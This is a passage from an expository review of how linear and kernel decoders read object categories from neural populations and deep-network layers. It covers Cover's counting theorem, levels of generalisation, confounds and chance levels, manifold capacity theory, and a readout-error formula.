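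An SVM with a free constant b has one more adjustable number, so N+1 replaces N in the formula. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the resulting count as an upper limit, whether or not the points are in general position. For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two are the diagonal labelling that the linear readout could not separate in the earlier four-point example and the same labelling with the classes swapped. In three dimensions the count rises to 16, which is why adding the product of the two coordinates made the classes separable.

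The share of labellings that are separable, C(p, N)/2ᵖ, equals the probability that p − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than N heads. The share is 1 when there are no more points than dimensions. As *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes, it is exactly one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and it tends to zero as the number of points grows further.

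The image set that Cadieu and colleagues used has 1,960 images, so 80% of it gives 1,568 for training. If the representation is a network layer with 4,096 features and the points are in general position, every one of the 2¹⁵⁶⁸ two-class labellings of the training images is linearly separable. A hard-margin SVM would classify all the training images correctly even if the experimenter had labelled each one by tossing a coin, so perfect training accuracy shows nothing about the object classes.

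With 80 features instead of 4,096, fewer than one random labelling in 10³³⁵ is separable. Perfect training accuracy would then be overwhelming evidence that the representation is related to the labels. The share of labellings that are separable rises abruptly with the number of dimensions. For 1,568 points and hyperplanes through the origin, it is about 2% in 744 dimensions and about 98% in 824.

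The same argument applies to a new image. With 1,568 training images in 4,096 dimensions, some hyperplane that classifies all the training images correctly puts the new image in one class, and another puts it in the other. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, call this ambiguous generalisation. In 80 dimensions, only about 5% of new images would be ambiguous if all separable labellings were equally likely. When the dimensions outnumber the images, high test accuracy comes from the regulariser's bias towards small weights and a representation that suits this bias, rather than from the constraint of linearity. For instance, the representation may place new images of dogs near the training images of dogs.

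Häberle and Bölcskei also point out that general position usually fails for data with low-dimensional structure. If the feature vectors span only r dimensions, at most C(p, r) labellings are separable, however many features the layer has. If the 1,568 vectors spanned only 300 of the 4,096 dimensions, a random labelling would almost never be separable. An experimenter can check for this by computing the rank of the feature matrix, or by shuffling the labels and refitting the decoder. Trial-to-trial noise shifts neural responses in every direction, so recordings with more neurons than trials will usually be in general position.

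### Levels of generalisation

Suppose an experimenter labels images at random, shows each one many times, fits the decoder to some of the trials and tests it on the others. If there are more neurons than images and the noise is low, the decoder will score well on the test trials even though the labels are arbitrary. A high score with the labels "cat" and "dog" in the same design is therefore not good evidence of a boundary between cats and dogs.

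Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make the same point about the retina. Two photographs evoke different retinal patterns, so a linear decoder can distinguish them on new trials even though the manifolds for cats and dogs are badly tangled. Using more photographs doesn't help if the same ones appear in training and testing, because a decoder with one weight per response channel can overfit a large set too. They therefore distinguish new measurements of the same stimuli, new stimuli from the same population, and stimuli from a different population. In object recognition, it helps to divide the second case further, since a new image may show an object that appeared in training or a new one.

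| Test material | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New trials of the training images | The responses distinguish those images | Whether the class matters at all |
| New images of the same objects | Identity can be read out across the changes of view tested | Whether other members of the class fall on the same side |
| New objects of the same class | The boundary holds for the class, as sampled | Which features the boundary depends on |
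| A new domain, such as sketches after photographs | The boundary depends on features that both domains share | Whether it holds in domains further away |

Scores can differ greatly between the first two rows. In *View-invariant object representation in anterior and posterior inferotemporal cortex*, Okamura, Fukano and colleagues (2025) recorded from macaque areas TE and TEO, the front and back parts of IT. Each set contained four similar objects, made by deforming a prototype, in four views 30 degrees apart. They trained an SVM to tell one object from the other three at a single viewing angle and scored it with d′, which measures how far apart two classes are in units of their spread and is zero at chance. For objects whose different views the monkeys had learned to associate, d′ in TE was 2.53 at the training angle and about 0.28 when the object had turned by 30 degrees. These values correspond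 to about 90% and 56% correct, assuming equally common classes and an unbiased threshold.

A hyperplane in TE could still separate the objects across views despite the drop in accuracy. The SVM was trained on one view of each object, so its training data contained no information about how the responses change as the object turns. Training it on several views and testing it on another would be a fairer test of separability. Tafazoli and colleagues' single-view test in rats has the same limitation, though training on one view suits the question of how much the animal could infer from one look.

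### Changes of position, size and context in V4 and IT

Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, compared populations of neurons in V4 and IT. The two areas encoded natural images with similar fidelity, so a test limited to identifying which picture the monkey had seen would have found little difference. But IT was better at discriminating objects across changes in position, scale and context.

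Cleaner recordings from IT can't easily explain this pattern, because they should have helped with the natural images too. A third comparison, in which Rust and DiCarlo scrambled the natural images while preserving some of their statistics, also counts against that explanation. The scrambling affected the IT population much more than V4. IT therefore seems to respond to particular conjunctions of features and to tolerate changes that leave the object the same.

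Rust and DiCarlo traced the gain in tolerance to two properties of single neurons. IT neurons are less sensitive to changes that preserve an object's identity, partly because they respond to a larger region of the visual field. Their ranking of objects is also more consistent within that region. If a neuron responds more strongly to cars than to faces at every position, it can contribute to a weighted sum that separates the two, even if its firing rate varies greatly with position.

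DiCarlo and colleagues' review, which draws on this experiment and an earlier one, reports that a linear decoder of IT generalised almost perfectly across shifts of 1.5 and 3 degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about 2) and across changes to between a third and three times the original size. Accuracy approached its ceiling with a few hundred neurons. These changes in position and size are moderate, and other kinds of change may be harder. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, the neurons' preferences among objects were more stable under large changes of size and position than under large rotations or changes of viewpoint, at least between 80 and 110 milliseconds after the image appeared.

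### From one image style to another

People recognise a chair in a photograph, a cartoon or a pencil sketch. The visual system might do this by making IT responses similar across styles, so that one readout works for all of them, or it might need a more elaborate decoder after IT. Researchers at EPFL and MIT tried to distinguish these possibilities by fitting a linear decoder to one style and applying it to the others with its weights unchanged.

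In an early report, *Primate Inferotemporal Cortex Neurons Generalize Better to Novel Image Distributions*, Gusti Bagus, Marques and colleagues trained a decoder on responses from 71 IT recording sites to images in one style. It scored 73% on two-way choices in that style and averaged 68% on twelve other styles. Chance was 50%, so the decoder kept roughly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The team applied the same procedure to units from the penultimate layers of artificial networks, choosing the number of units so that accuracy in the training style was also 73%. Accuracy on the other styles averaged 60%.

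Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues (2024) give more detail on the design in *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better*. They recorded from two macaques with implanted electrode arrays. The training images were computer-generated objects on natural backgrounds, and the test styles included silhouettes, outlines, mosaics, paintings and colour photographs. Each style had at least 60 images covering ten object classes. The decoder was a ridge classifier (least squares with an L2 penalty) rather than an SVM, so the result concerns linear readouts in general.

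The 2024 paper concludes that IT with a fixed linear decoder is sufficient to match human accuracy on the new styles, but this is an extrapolation. Gusti Bagus and colleagues fitted curves to accuracy as the numbers of sites and training images grew, and estimated that about 800 sites and 1,000 images would reach the human level. They checked the method against a separate set of recordings, but only for images in the training style. For the new styles, their main analysis left out any style for which the curve overestimated accuracy within the range of the data, which could bias the estimate upwards. The measured 68% does show that much of the boundary carries over to the new styles.

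Among 155 artificial networks, those whose features better predicted IT responses also tended to generalise better to the new styles (correlation 0.46). Fine-tuning one network to resemble IT more closely also improved its accuracy on those styles, but further training on object labels alone did not.

In a related task, *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction* reports that linear classification of responses at 384 IT sites identified the objects in line drawings and sketches with about 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. This is compatible with the idea that larger recordings would raise scores on unusual styles.

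Some new domains are much harder to generalize to than others. Madan, Xiao and Cao (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, studied the reverse problem of predicting IT responses from network features. They used 8,233 natural images and seven monkeys, and split the images by properties such as contrast, hue and saturation so that the test images fell outside the training range. Some models kept only 20% of their usual performance. The distance between training and test images in the feature space of an object-recognition network strongly predicted the drop. A transfer score is therefore hard to interpret without measuring how far apart the two domains are.

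### When accuracy is well below 100%

According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas, claiming linear separability from decoding requires accuracy so high that measurement noise can account for the remaining errors. Most results fall short of this. An accuracy of 84% could mean that the classes overlap, but it could also come from trial noise, too few recorded neurons or too few training images.

Suppose each of two classes has a fixed mean response, and single trials scatter around it with Gaussian noise. Without the noise, the representation consists of two points, and any hyperplane between them separates the classes. On single trials, the decoder's scores for each class follow a normal distribution. If the two means are d′ standard deviations apart and the boundary is halfway between them, accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At d′ = 2,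 accuracy is Φ(1), or 84%. Averaging four trials halves the standard deviation of the noise, so d′ becomes 4 and accuracy rises to Φ(2), or 98%.

The scatter could instead come from differences between images, because some cars produce responses much like those to faces. Averaging repeated trials of the same image would not reduce these differences, so accuracy would stay at 84%. The table gives both cases and an intermediate one in which trials and images contribute equally to the variance. All three cases assume that the experimenter has found the best boundary.

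| Trials averaged per image | All variance from trial noise | Half from each | All variance from differences between images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 89.7% | 84.1% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 91.5% | 84.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92.1% | 84.1% |

An experimenter who has shown each image several times can estimate which column applies. The variance of the decoder's score across repeats of one image is trial noise. The variance of the images' average scores within a class, minus the part due to trial noise, reflects real differences between the images. From these two variances, the experimenter can predict how accurate the decoder would be with unlimited repeats. A decoder of an artificial network usually has no trial noise to remove, so its errors have a different mix of causes from those of a decoder of neurons.

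Adding neurons can have the same effect as averaging trials. If each neuron has a d′ of 0.2 and the noise is independent between neurons, 100 neurons give a d′ of 2 and 400 give a d′ of 4. Shared noise is harder to remove. If all the neurons respond more to the same class and every pair has a noise correlation of just 0.01, d′ cannot exceed 2 however many neurons the experimenter records. The correlation has to be estimated from neurons recorded at the same time, because combining neurons from different sessions removes it.

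A *learning curve* plots test accuracy against the number of neurons or training images. If accuracy is still rising at the largest sample, it understates what a linear readout could achieve. In Okamura and colleagues' data, d′ for TE at a 30-degree difference stopped rising at about 48 cells, so recording more cells of the same kind would probably not have raised it much. For the objects with learned associations between views, the TEO curve was still rising at 72 cells. Comparing the two areas at these sample sizes could therefore underestimate how well TEO separates the objects relative to TE.

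The experimenter should measure the curve for training images separately. In a simulation in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, two variables remained linearly separable as the directions that encoded them became less perpendicular, but a classifier fitted to a few noisy samples performed poorly. The radius and dimension of the object manifolds partly determine how quickly the curve rises. A large gap between training and test accuracy also suggests too few images or too little regularisation, so the experimenter should choose C again for each training-set size.

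If adding neurons or training images no longer improves accuracy, and averaging more trials doesn't help, the remaining errors probably come from overlap between the classes. Even then, a curved boundary might separate the classes, or the area might contain informative neurons that the electrodes missed.

### Chance levels and dependent folds

Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% accuracy on average, but when one class is more common, always choosing it does better. Okamura and colleagues' SVM distinguished one object from three others, so a decoder that always answered "one of the other three" would be right 75% of the time. Their d′ avoids this problem because it compares how often the decoder picks the target when it is present with how often it picks it when it is absent, so a decoder that gives every image the same answer gets a d′ of zero.

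A decoder can also score high by luck when the test set is small. On 40 images from two equal classes, random guessing gets at least 25 right, or 62.5%, about 8% of the time. A decoder needs 26 correct, or 65%, for its score to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 400 independent images, about 54% is enough.

Experimenters can also estimate chance accuracy directly by shuffling the labels many times and repeating the entire procedure each time, including any selection of neurons or tuning of C. Whether they shuffle labels by object or by image should depend on the claim. For a claim about new objects, all images of an object should get the same shuffled label, because shuffling labels image by image would treat 40 pictures of one car as 40 independent pieces of evidence about cars.

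Cadieu and colleagues' image set has seven categories, each with seven objects, and an average of 40 images per object, or 280 per category. If the decoder's errors on two images of the same object have a correlation of 0.2, 280 images give an estimate of accuracy about as precise as 32 independent images would.

Cross-validation adds another kind of dependence because its training sets overlap. With five folds, any two training sets share three-quarters of their images, so an unusual image affects several of the fitted boundaries. Treating the five scores as independent measurements usually makes the standard error too small. Repeating the procedure with new random splits reduces the influence of any one split but adds no data. Varoquaux and colleagues found that a cross-validated score can be off by ten percentage points, and this applies however many times the experimenter divides the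 same images.

Okamura and colleagues obtained 25 values of d′ by re-dividing their data and compared them with 25 values from random labels. Their test treats all the values as independent, but the re-divisions reuse the same data, so the p-values are likely to be too small. They also required significance in five consecutive time windows, but these were not independent either, because neighbouring windows shared 80 of their 100 milliseconds. A better check is whether the two monkeys agree. At a 30-degree difference, TE decoding was significant in each animal for the objects with learned associations. At 90 degrees it was significant only when the two animals' data were pooled, so tolerance of such large rotations is much less certain.

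### Backgrounds and brightness

Testing a decoder on held-out images cannot reveal a shortcut that works as well on those images as on the training images. If every car in the collection stands on a road and every face is indoors, a decoder can score highly on new cars and new faces by distinguishing roads from rooms. Cadieu and colleagues' image set avoids this by pairing each object with a randomly chosen background and using each background only once. The background therefore has no systematic relation to the category, and the decoder can't recognise it from training. The drawback is that objects often appear where they would never be in real life.

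Brightness caused a similar problem in Tafazoli and colleagues' recordings from rats. When they included all pairs of objects, the middle areas LM and LI had the most information about object identity across views, and the last area, LL, was not distinctive. When they kept only pairs of nearly equal brightness, LI and LL had more of this information than V1 and LM. Tafazoli and colleagues argue that brightness would fail as a cue in natural vision, where each object produces thousands of different images, and that it worked in the laboratory only because an experiment can test so few of them. To decode whole populations, they had to relax the brightness criterion slightly, and even then only three pairs of objects qualified.

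Matching images on brightness removes only the cue the experimenter thought of. Fitting the same decoder to the raw pixels and to a model of V1 can reveal other cues. DiCarlo and colleagues report that V1-like models do better than pixels but remain far below human performance on realistic recognition problems. If the V1 model scores as well as IT on an image set, the set is too easy to show that IT has made the classes easier to separate.

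## Which geometric properties of the classes make a linear readout succeed

A linear decoder can reach the same accuracy on two representations even if the classes are far apart but widely spread in one, and close together but compact in the other. A theory from statistical physics measures ease of separation by the number of objects a hyperplane can separate, rather than by accuracy. It traces this number to a few measurable properties of the object manifolds: their size, the number of directions in which they extend, and how similar their average responses are.

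### Manifold capacity

Suppose a representation has N dimensions and contains P object manifolds, each randomly assigned to one of two classes with equal probability. When P and N are large, the probability that some hyperplane puts every point of every manifold on the correct side drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as P/N passes a critical value. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, call this value the *manifold capacity*, α. With a capacity of 0.1, a hyperplane in a space of 1,000 neurons can typically separate up to 100 randomly labeled objects.

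If every view of an object evoked the same response, each manifold would be a single point. By Cover's theorem, half of all labellings are linearly separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions, so the capacity for points is 2, and no manifold can exceed it. At the other extreme, M images of one object may be no more alike than images of different objects. For P objects, the hyperplane then has to separate MP unrelated points, and the capacity falls to 2/M.

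To measure capacity directly, Cohen and colleagues project the responses onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until only half of the random labellings of the classes are separable. The capacity is the number of classes, P, divided by the number of dimensions left.

### Radius and dimension

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, worked out what happens between these extremes. Their simplest manifold is a line segment, which is roughly what a population traces out when an image's contrast changes and every response grows or shrinks in proportion. The segment consists of the points x + sRu, where x is its centre, u is a random direction vector about as long as x, and s runs from −1 to 1. The radius R is thus the segment's half-length relative to the size of the centres. The capacity is given by

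1/α = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan R.

At R = 0 the capacity is 2, the same as for points. At R = 1 it falls to 1, because the two ends of each segment, x + u and x − u, are uncorrelated, and separating P segments is equivalent to separating 2P random points. If the segments become infinitely long, the hyperplane has to run parallel to all of them or it will cut through one. This constraint leaves N − P of the N dimensions for separating the P centres. A hyperplane can separate up to two random points per dimension, so at capacity P = 2(N − P), which gives P/N = 2/3.

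An object that varies in D directions can be modelled as a D-dimensional ball. If the balls are infinitely large, each object uses up D dimensions, and the same reasoning gives α = 1/(D + ½). With ten directions of variation the capacity is about 0.095, so a hyperplane needs more than ten neurons per object. For balls with R = 1 the capacity is 2/(D + 1). When D is large and R isn't too small, a good approximation is

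α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

Halving the dimension D always doubles the capacity, but the benefit of halving the radius R depends on the starting radius. Going from R = 1 to R = 0.5 raises the capacity by 150%, from 2/D to 5/D, while going from R = 4 to R = 2 raises it by only 18%.

Real manifolds aren't balls, so the theory defines an effective radius and dimension for arbitrary shapes using *anchor points*, which are related to an SVM's support vectors. When a maximum-margin hyperplane separates whole manifolds, its weights are a combination of anchor points, at most one from each manifold or its convex hull. A manifold's anchor point moves when the other objects move or change labels. The effective radius measures how widely the anchor points scatter compared with the distance between manifold centres, and the effective dimension measures how many directions they scatter in. Parts of the manifold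 that never touch a boundary don't affect either measure.

### Correlated centres and labels that are not random

The 2015 theory assumed that the manifolds' positions were unrelated, which is unrealistic for objects. The average responses to cats and dogs probably resemble each other more than either resembles the average response to trucks. Random labels put cats and dogs in opposite classes half the time, and the hyperplane then has to pass through the narrow gap between them. Cohen and colleagues extended the theory to manifolds with correlated centres and showed that these correlations lower the capacity.

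The same clustering helps a decoder tell animals from vehicles. A representation can therefore have low capacity and still support very accurate decoding of natural categories. Capacity describes how well a representation supports linear separation of arbitrary groupings of objects, while most decoding experiments test one grouping that the experimenter chose because it makes sense to people.

*Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) drops the coin tosses. It replaces the two classes with continuous target values, which can be correlated from one manifold to the next, and asks how many manifolds per dimension a weighted sum can handle. For spherical manifolds, other things being equal, the capacity depends on the radius only through

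R √(1 − γ) / √(1 − ψ),

where ψ is the strength of the correlation between centres and γ the strength of the correlation between the manifolds' axes. Raising ψ from 0 to 0.75 has the same effect as doubling the radius. Raising γ by the same amount would cancel it, since a readout can ignore variation more cheaply when all the objects vary in the same directions. Simulations with 250 manifolds agreed with the formula, but these were synthetic data, and a regression task isn't the same as an SVM's two-class problem.

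### Capacity across the layers of deep networks

Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in AlexNet and VGG-16, two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Each manifold was the set of responses to images of one class, such as "giant panda", and they averaged over five selections of 50 classes. For one set of manifolds, they kept only the top-scoring tenth of each class's images, about 100 per class.

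The mean dimension of these manifolds fell from more than 80 in AlexNet's early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and their mean radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8. For a dimension of 80 and a radius of 1.4, the approximation for balls gives a capacity of about 0.019, so separating 50 classes under random labels would take a representation with about 2,600 dimensions. For a dimension of 20 and a radius of 0.8, the capacity is about 0.13, and about 390 dimensions would be enough.

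The capacity for pixels is close to 2/100, the value for 100 unrelated points per class. This means photographs of pandas are hardly easier to group in pixel space than photographs picked at random. Cohen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by shuffling images between classes. At the pixel layer, the shuffled manifolds had much the same geometry as the real ones. Capacity didn't increase through the network for shuffled manifolds, and it increased very little for real ones when the network had random weights. The increase for real manifolds therefore depends on training as well as architecture.

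Most of the increase in capacity comes from the fall in dimension. In the rough calculation above, changing only the dimension gives 59% of the final capacity, while changing only the radius gives 25%. Cohen and colleagues made the comparison layer by layer, replacing each manifold with a ball that had its measured dimension at that layer but its radius at the pixels. These balls had about 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When the balls instead had the measured radius and the dimension at the pixels, capacity rose only a little.

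Correlations between class centres also decreased across the layers of the trained network. When Cohen and colleagues randomised the centres without changing the shapes, capacity rose, especially in the early layers, where the correlations were high. Single operations often improved one property while worsening another. Replacing negative values with zero usually reduced the radius and the correlations but raised the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, reduced the radius and dimension but usually raised the correlations. Sequences of operations with trained weights gave a more consistent improvement.

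Capacity can also distinguish networks whose accuracy improves for different reasons. A network can learn a task mainly by adjusting its final readout, with hardly any change to its internal features. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, used a scale factor to control how much a network's features changed as it learned to classify small photographs. Test accuracy rose whether the features changed a little or a lot, but the change in capacity tracked how much they had changed.

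The number of images per class affects all of these measurements. For unrelated points, capacity falls from 0.2 with ten images per object to 0.02 with a hundred, even for the same representation. Cohen and colleagues therefore divided each capacity by its value for unrelated points. Manifolds made from all of the roughly 1,000 images in a class had a lower absolute capacity than those made from the top tenth, but their relative capacity showed a larger improvement, reaching about ten. Comparisons between two brain areas should use the same images for both, because a difference in sampling could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in geometry.

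Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by using smoother manifolds, each made by shifting or shearing a single photograph in small steps. They could sample these manifolds densely enough to estimate the capacity for infinitely many images. For the largest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last layer.

### Object manifolds in the mouse visual cortex

*Object manifold geometry across the mouse cortical visual hierarchy* applies the theory to brain recordings. The experimenters showed mice films of four computer-generated objects that changed in position, size, pose and lighting, and used calcium imaging to record from ten visual areas. They computed capacity from 128 simultaneously recorded neurons per area.

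Capacity was higher in three areas at the side of the visual cortex (LM, LI and AL) than in the primary visual cortex (V1), and lower than in V1 in the other six areas. A linear decoder of object identity also performed better in LM, LI and AL. The capacity measurement adds an explanation for this in LM and AL, where the manifolds had both a smaller radius and a smaller dimension.

There are reasons to be careful with this explanation. A journal reviewer asked whether the estimate of dimension was cross-validated, because trial noise scatters responses in many directions and can inflate the estimate. An area with less noisy responses would then seem to have simpler manifolds. The reviewer also pointed out that neurons in LM, LI and AL tend to respond to the upper visual field, so their receptive fields may have covered the objects better. The experimenters had repeated the decoding with neurons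 that all responded to the same region, about 20 degrees wide, and decoding was still best in those three areas. That makes position a less likely explanation for the decoding result, but it doesn't settle whether noise affected the estimate of dimension.

Four objects are also very few for a theory about large numbers of objects. For four points in general position and hyperplanes through the origin, the share of separable labellings is 12.5% in one dimension, 50% in two and 87.5% in three. For 100 points, the share rises from about 2% in 40 dimensions to about 98% in 60, which is much closer to a threshold. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on deep networks, capacity depended only modestly on the number of objects and seemed to level off at about 50 objects.

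*Sensory cortex plasticity supports auditory social learning* applies the theory for large numbers of manifolds to only two, the responses to a "go" sound and a "no-go" sound. Random labels put both sounds in the same class half the time, which the animal's task never requires. For a single pair of classes, an ordinary decoder tests separability more directly.

Chou and colleagues use a version of capacity that is defined for any finite set of manifolds, including correlated ones. Draw random labels and flip the sign of every manifold labelled −1. All the combinations of points from these manifolds with positive or zero weights form a cone. Then draw a random vector t of N standard normal numbers and project it onto the cone. The capacity is given by

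1/α = (1/P) × the average squared length of the projection.

Suppose the manifolds are P mutually orthogonal points, each at distance 1 from the origin. Each point contributes the square of a standard normal variable when the variable is positive and zero otherwise, which averages ½. The total averages P/2, so 1/α = ½ and the capacity is 2, as before. Larger manifolds widen the cone, which lengthens the projection and lowers the capacity. The difference between the calculated capacity and the capacity found by direct simulation shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the measure does not need a large P. It still averages over random labels, whereas an SVM's margin describes one labelling and depends on the points that are hardest to separate.

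### Category training in macaque V4 and IT

When a monkey learns to sort images into new categories, the responses of its visual areas might change, or later areas might just use the same responses differently. A decoder that the experimenter refits at each stage of training can help distinguish these possibilities, because each fit adapts to the current responses. If the decoder improves, the responses have probably changed.

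In *Changes in tuning curves, not neural population covariance, improve category separability*, Feather, Sha and colleagues (2025) followed neural populations in V4 and IT over several days of training. The images varied in two attributes, and the category boundary depended on a combination of the two. As the monkey learned from feedback, the two categories became more separable in both areas, and the change was larger in IT.

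The improvement came from changes in tuning, meaning each neuron's average response to each image. Tuning determines where the centres of the two response clouds lie. The clouds' shape also depends on how the neurons' fluctuations are correlated across trials, and these correlations made the categories less separable than they would have been if the neurons were independent. Combining neurons recorded in different sessions would therefore have overestimated the separability. The conference abstract reporting this finding gives the direction of the changes but not their size, so it isn't clear how much of the monkey's improvement they could explain.

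### A formula for the readout's error

Capacity concerns whether a separating hyperplane exists, not how often a readout fitted to a few examples will err on new images. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for that error rate. They describe each image by a few underlying variables, such as an object's size, position and angle, and define a task by a hyperplane through the space of those variables. One task might be to tell objects on the left from objects on the right.

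The readout learns by a Hebbian rule. Its weights are the average of yᵢxᵢ over p training images, so for balanced labels they point along the difference between the two class means. If responses and variables follow a joint normal distribution, and the numbers of neurons, variables and training images are all large, the average error over all such tasks is

E = (1/π) arctan √( π/(2p c² PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 ).

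Error falls as any of the four geometric terms rises:

- c, the *neural-latent correlation*, measures how strongly the responses vary with the underlying variables.
- PR, the *participation ratio*, is the effective number of dimensions of the responses. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero elsewhere, PR is k.
- f, the *signal-signal factorisation*, is high when the population encodes different variables in perpendicular directions with adequate variance in each. Its maximum is 1.
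- s, the *signal-noise factorisation*, is high when unrelated variability lies outside the directions that encode the variables.

Only c and PR appear together with p, the number of training images, so they affect the error less as p grows. If c = 0.1, PR = 8, f = 0.8 and s = 4, the error is about 32% with 10 training images and 22% with 100. More training never brings it below 19.6%, because that limit depends only on f and s.

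Wakhloo and colleagues tested the formula on existing recordings from V4 and IT, made while two macaques viewed 64 objects from eight categories. The objects in the images differed in six properties, including size, position and angle. The team used these properties to define tasks within one category at a time, such as separating chairs on the left from chairs on the right. The predicted errors closely matched the measured ones. Error was lower for IT than for V4, and highest for the pixels.

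The four terms give some idea why. The neural-latent correlation rose from pixels to V4 to IT, and signal-noise factorisation was far higher in IT than in V4 or the pixels. Signal-signal factorisation improved from V4 to IT but was highest in the pixels, so it can't explain why the brain areas did better than the pixels. These results concern reading out an object's position or orientation. The experiment didn't test whether the same terms explain the separation of chairs from cars.

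The formula doesn't describe SVMs in general. With balanced classes and a small enough C, an SVM's weights point along the difference between the class means, and the formula should be a reasonable guide if the boundary also passes near the origin. With a larger C, an SVM can do better than the Hebbian readout. Suppose neuron A's response is the label, +1 or −1, plus a random fluctuation with a standard deviation of 1, and neuron B's response is the same fluctuation alone. The class means differ only in A, so the Hebbian readout ignores B and misclassifies about 16% of new trials, however many trials it learns from. Given enough trials, an SVM with a large C approaches the readout A − B, which equals the label exactly.

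Noise along the coding directions limits how low the Hebbian readout's error can go, though an SVM can sometimes achieve a lower error. Strengthening the signals and keeping noise out of the coding directions should help an SVM too, but experimenters shouldn't expect the formula to predict its error rate.

### High dimension can help or hurt

A higher dimension lowers manifold capacity, but it reduces the error in Wakhloo and colleagues' formula if the other terms stay fixed. This is because capacity depends on the most extreme points of each manifold, while the error depends mainly on typical points. To separate whole balls of radius R and dimension D, a hyperplane must have even the most extreme point of each ball on the correct side. For large D, Chung and colleagues found that this is like separating the centres with an extra margin of R√D. A typical point on a ball's surface extends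 only about R towards the hyperplane, so a few extreme points can make a manifold inseparable while barely reducing accuracy.

High dimension also helps a decoder with few training examples. The average of five dog images differs from the true average for dogs because of the peculiarities of those five. In a high-dimensional manifold, the peculiarities of a new dog image probably lie in other directions, so the error in the average has little effect on the new image's score.

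In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025) examined this trade-off using fMRI data from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 natural scenes. They used a class-mean decoder with five training examples per class. Accuracy rose rapidly from V1 to V4, mainly because the centres moved apart relative to the manifolds' radii. Dimension tended to fall, which alone would have lowered accuracy. In the early layers of deep networks, by contrast, decoding improved as dimension rose and was unrelated to the distance between centres.

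Distance and dimension varied considerably among the higher visual areas, but their effects on accuracy cancelled out, so areas with different geometry had nearly the same decoding accuracy.

Dimension may also change during learning. *Error equation predicts brain's ability to generalize*, in The Transmitter, reports that the February 2026 *Nature Neuroscience* version of Wakhloo and colleagues' work adds recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of rats learning to navigate. Dimension started low and rose as the animals improved. This fits the theory's prediction that the best code concentrates on the most informative variables when examples are scarce and adds the others later. Valeria Fascianelli, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who wasn't involved in the work, cautioned that dimension might shrink in tasks where the animal must find a hidden rule among many visual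 features.

The evidence on the visual hierarchy is also mixed. Wakhloo and colleagues found a higher dimension in macaque IT than in V4, but St-Yves and colleagues found no rise in the later visual areas of humans. The studies differ in species and method. An fMRI voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which probably makes the measured dimension lower than that of the neurons.

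## How the choice of kernel changes the question

Margin and manifold capacity both concern flat boundaries, but an SVM can also have a curved boundary if the experimenter replaces one step of the computation with a suitable *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two points are. High accuracy with a linear kernel is evidence that class information is explicit, whereas the same result with a flexible kernel shows only that the information is present in some form the decoder could learn from the available images.

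### The kernel trick

If each of the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is labelled with the product of its coordinates, the first two are positive and the last two negative. This is the earlier diagonal pattern moved to the origin, so no line can classify all four points correctly. A line can get at most three right, as x₁ + x₂ = 1 does.

The weights of a linear SVM are a combination of training points, so we can write its score for a new point z as

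f(z) = Σᵢ cᵢ (xᵢ·z) + b,

where cᵢ is positive for support vectors of the positive class, negative for those of the negative class, and zero for all other training points. The training points enter this formula only through the products xᵢ·z, and the same is true of the fitting. The SVM therefore still works if we replace x·z with a suitable kernel K(x, z). A simple choice is K(x, z) = (x·z)². With two coordinates it multiplies out to

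(x·z)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂².

This is an ordinary product between two points in a three-dimensional space, where x has the coordinates (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) and z has the corresponding ones. Squaring the product therefore amounts to moving every point into that space and fitting a flat boundary there. Both positive points land on (1, √2, 1) and both negative points on (1, −√2, 1), so a plane separates them. If each cᵢ is one-eighth of the point's label and b is zero, the score is z₁z₂, which is the rule that produced the labels.

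The kernel makes it unnecessary to compute the new coordinates. A response with 1,024 numbers has 524,800 different squares and pairwise products, and the kernel takes account of all of them with one dot product of two vectors and one squaring.

### A kernel that can fit any labels

The most common flexible choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²).

It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls.

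Suppose there are p training points, no two of them closer than a distance δ. Set every cᵢ to the point's label and b to zero. The score at a training point is then its own label plus contributions from the other p − 1 points, none larger than exp(−δ²/2σ²). If these contributions can't add up to 1, every training point has a score with the correct sign. That is guaranteed when

σ < δ / √(2 ln(p − 1)).

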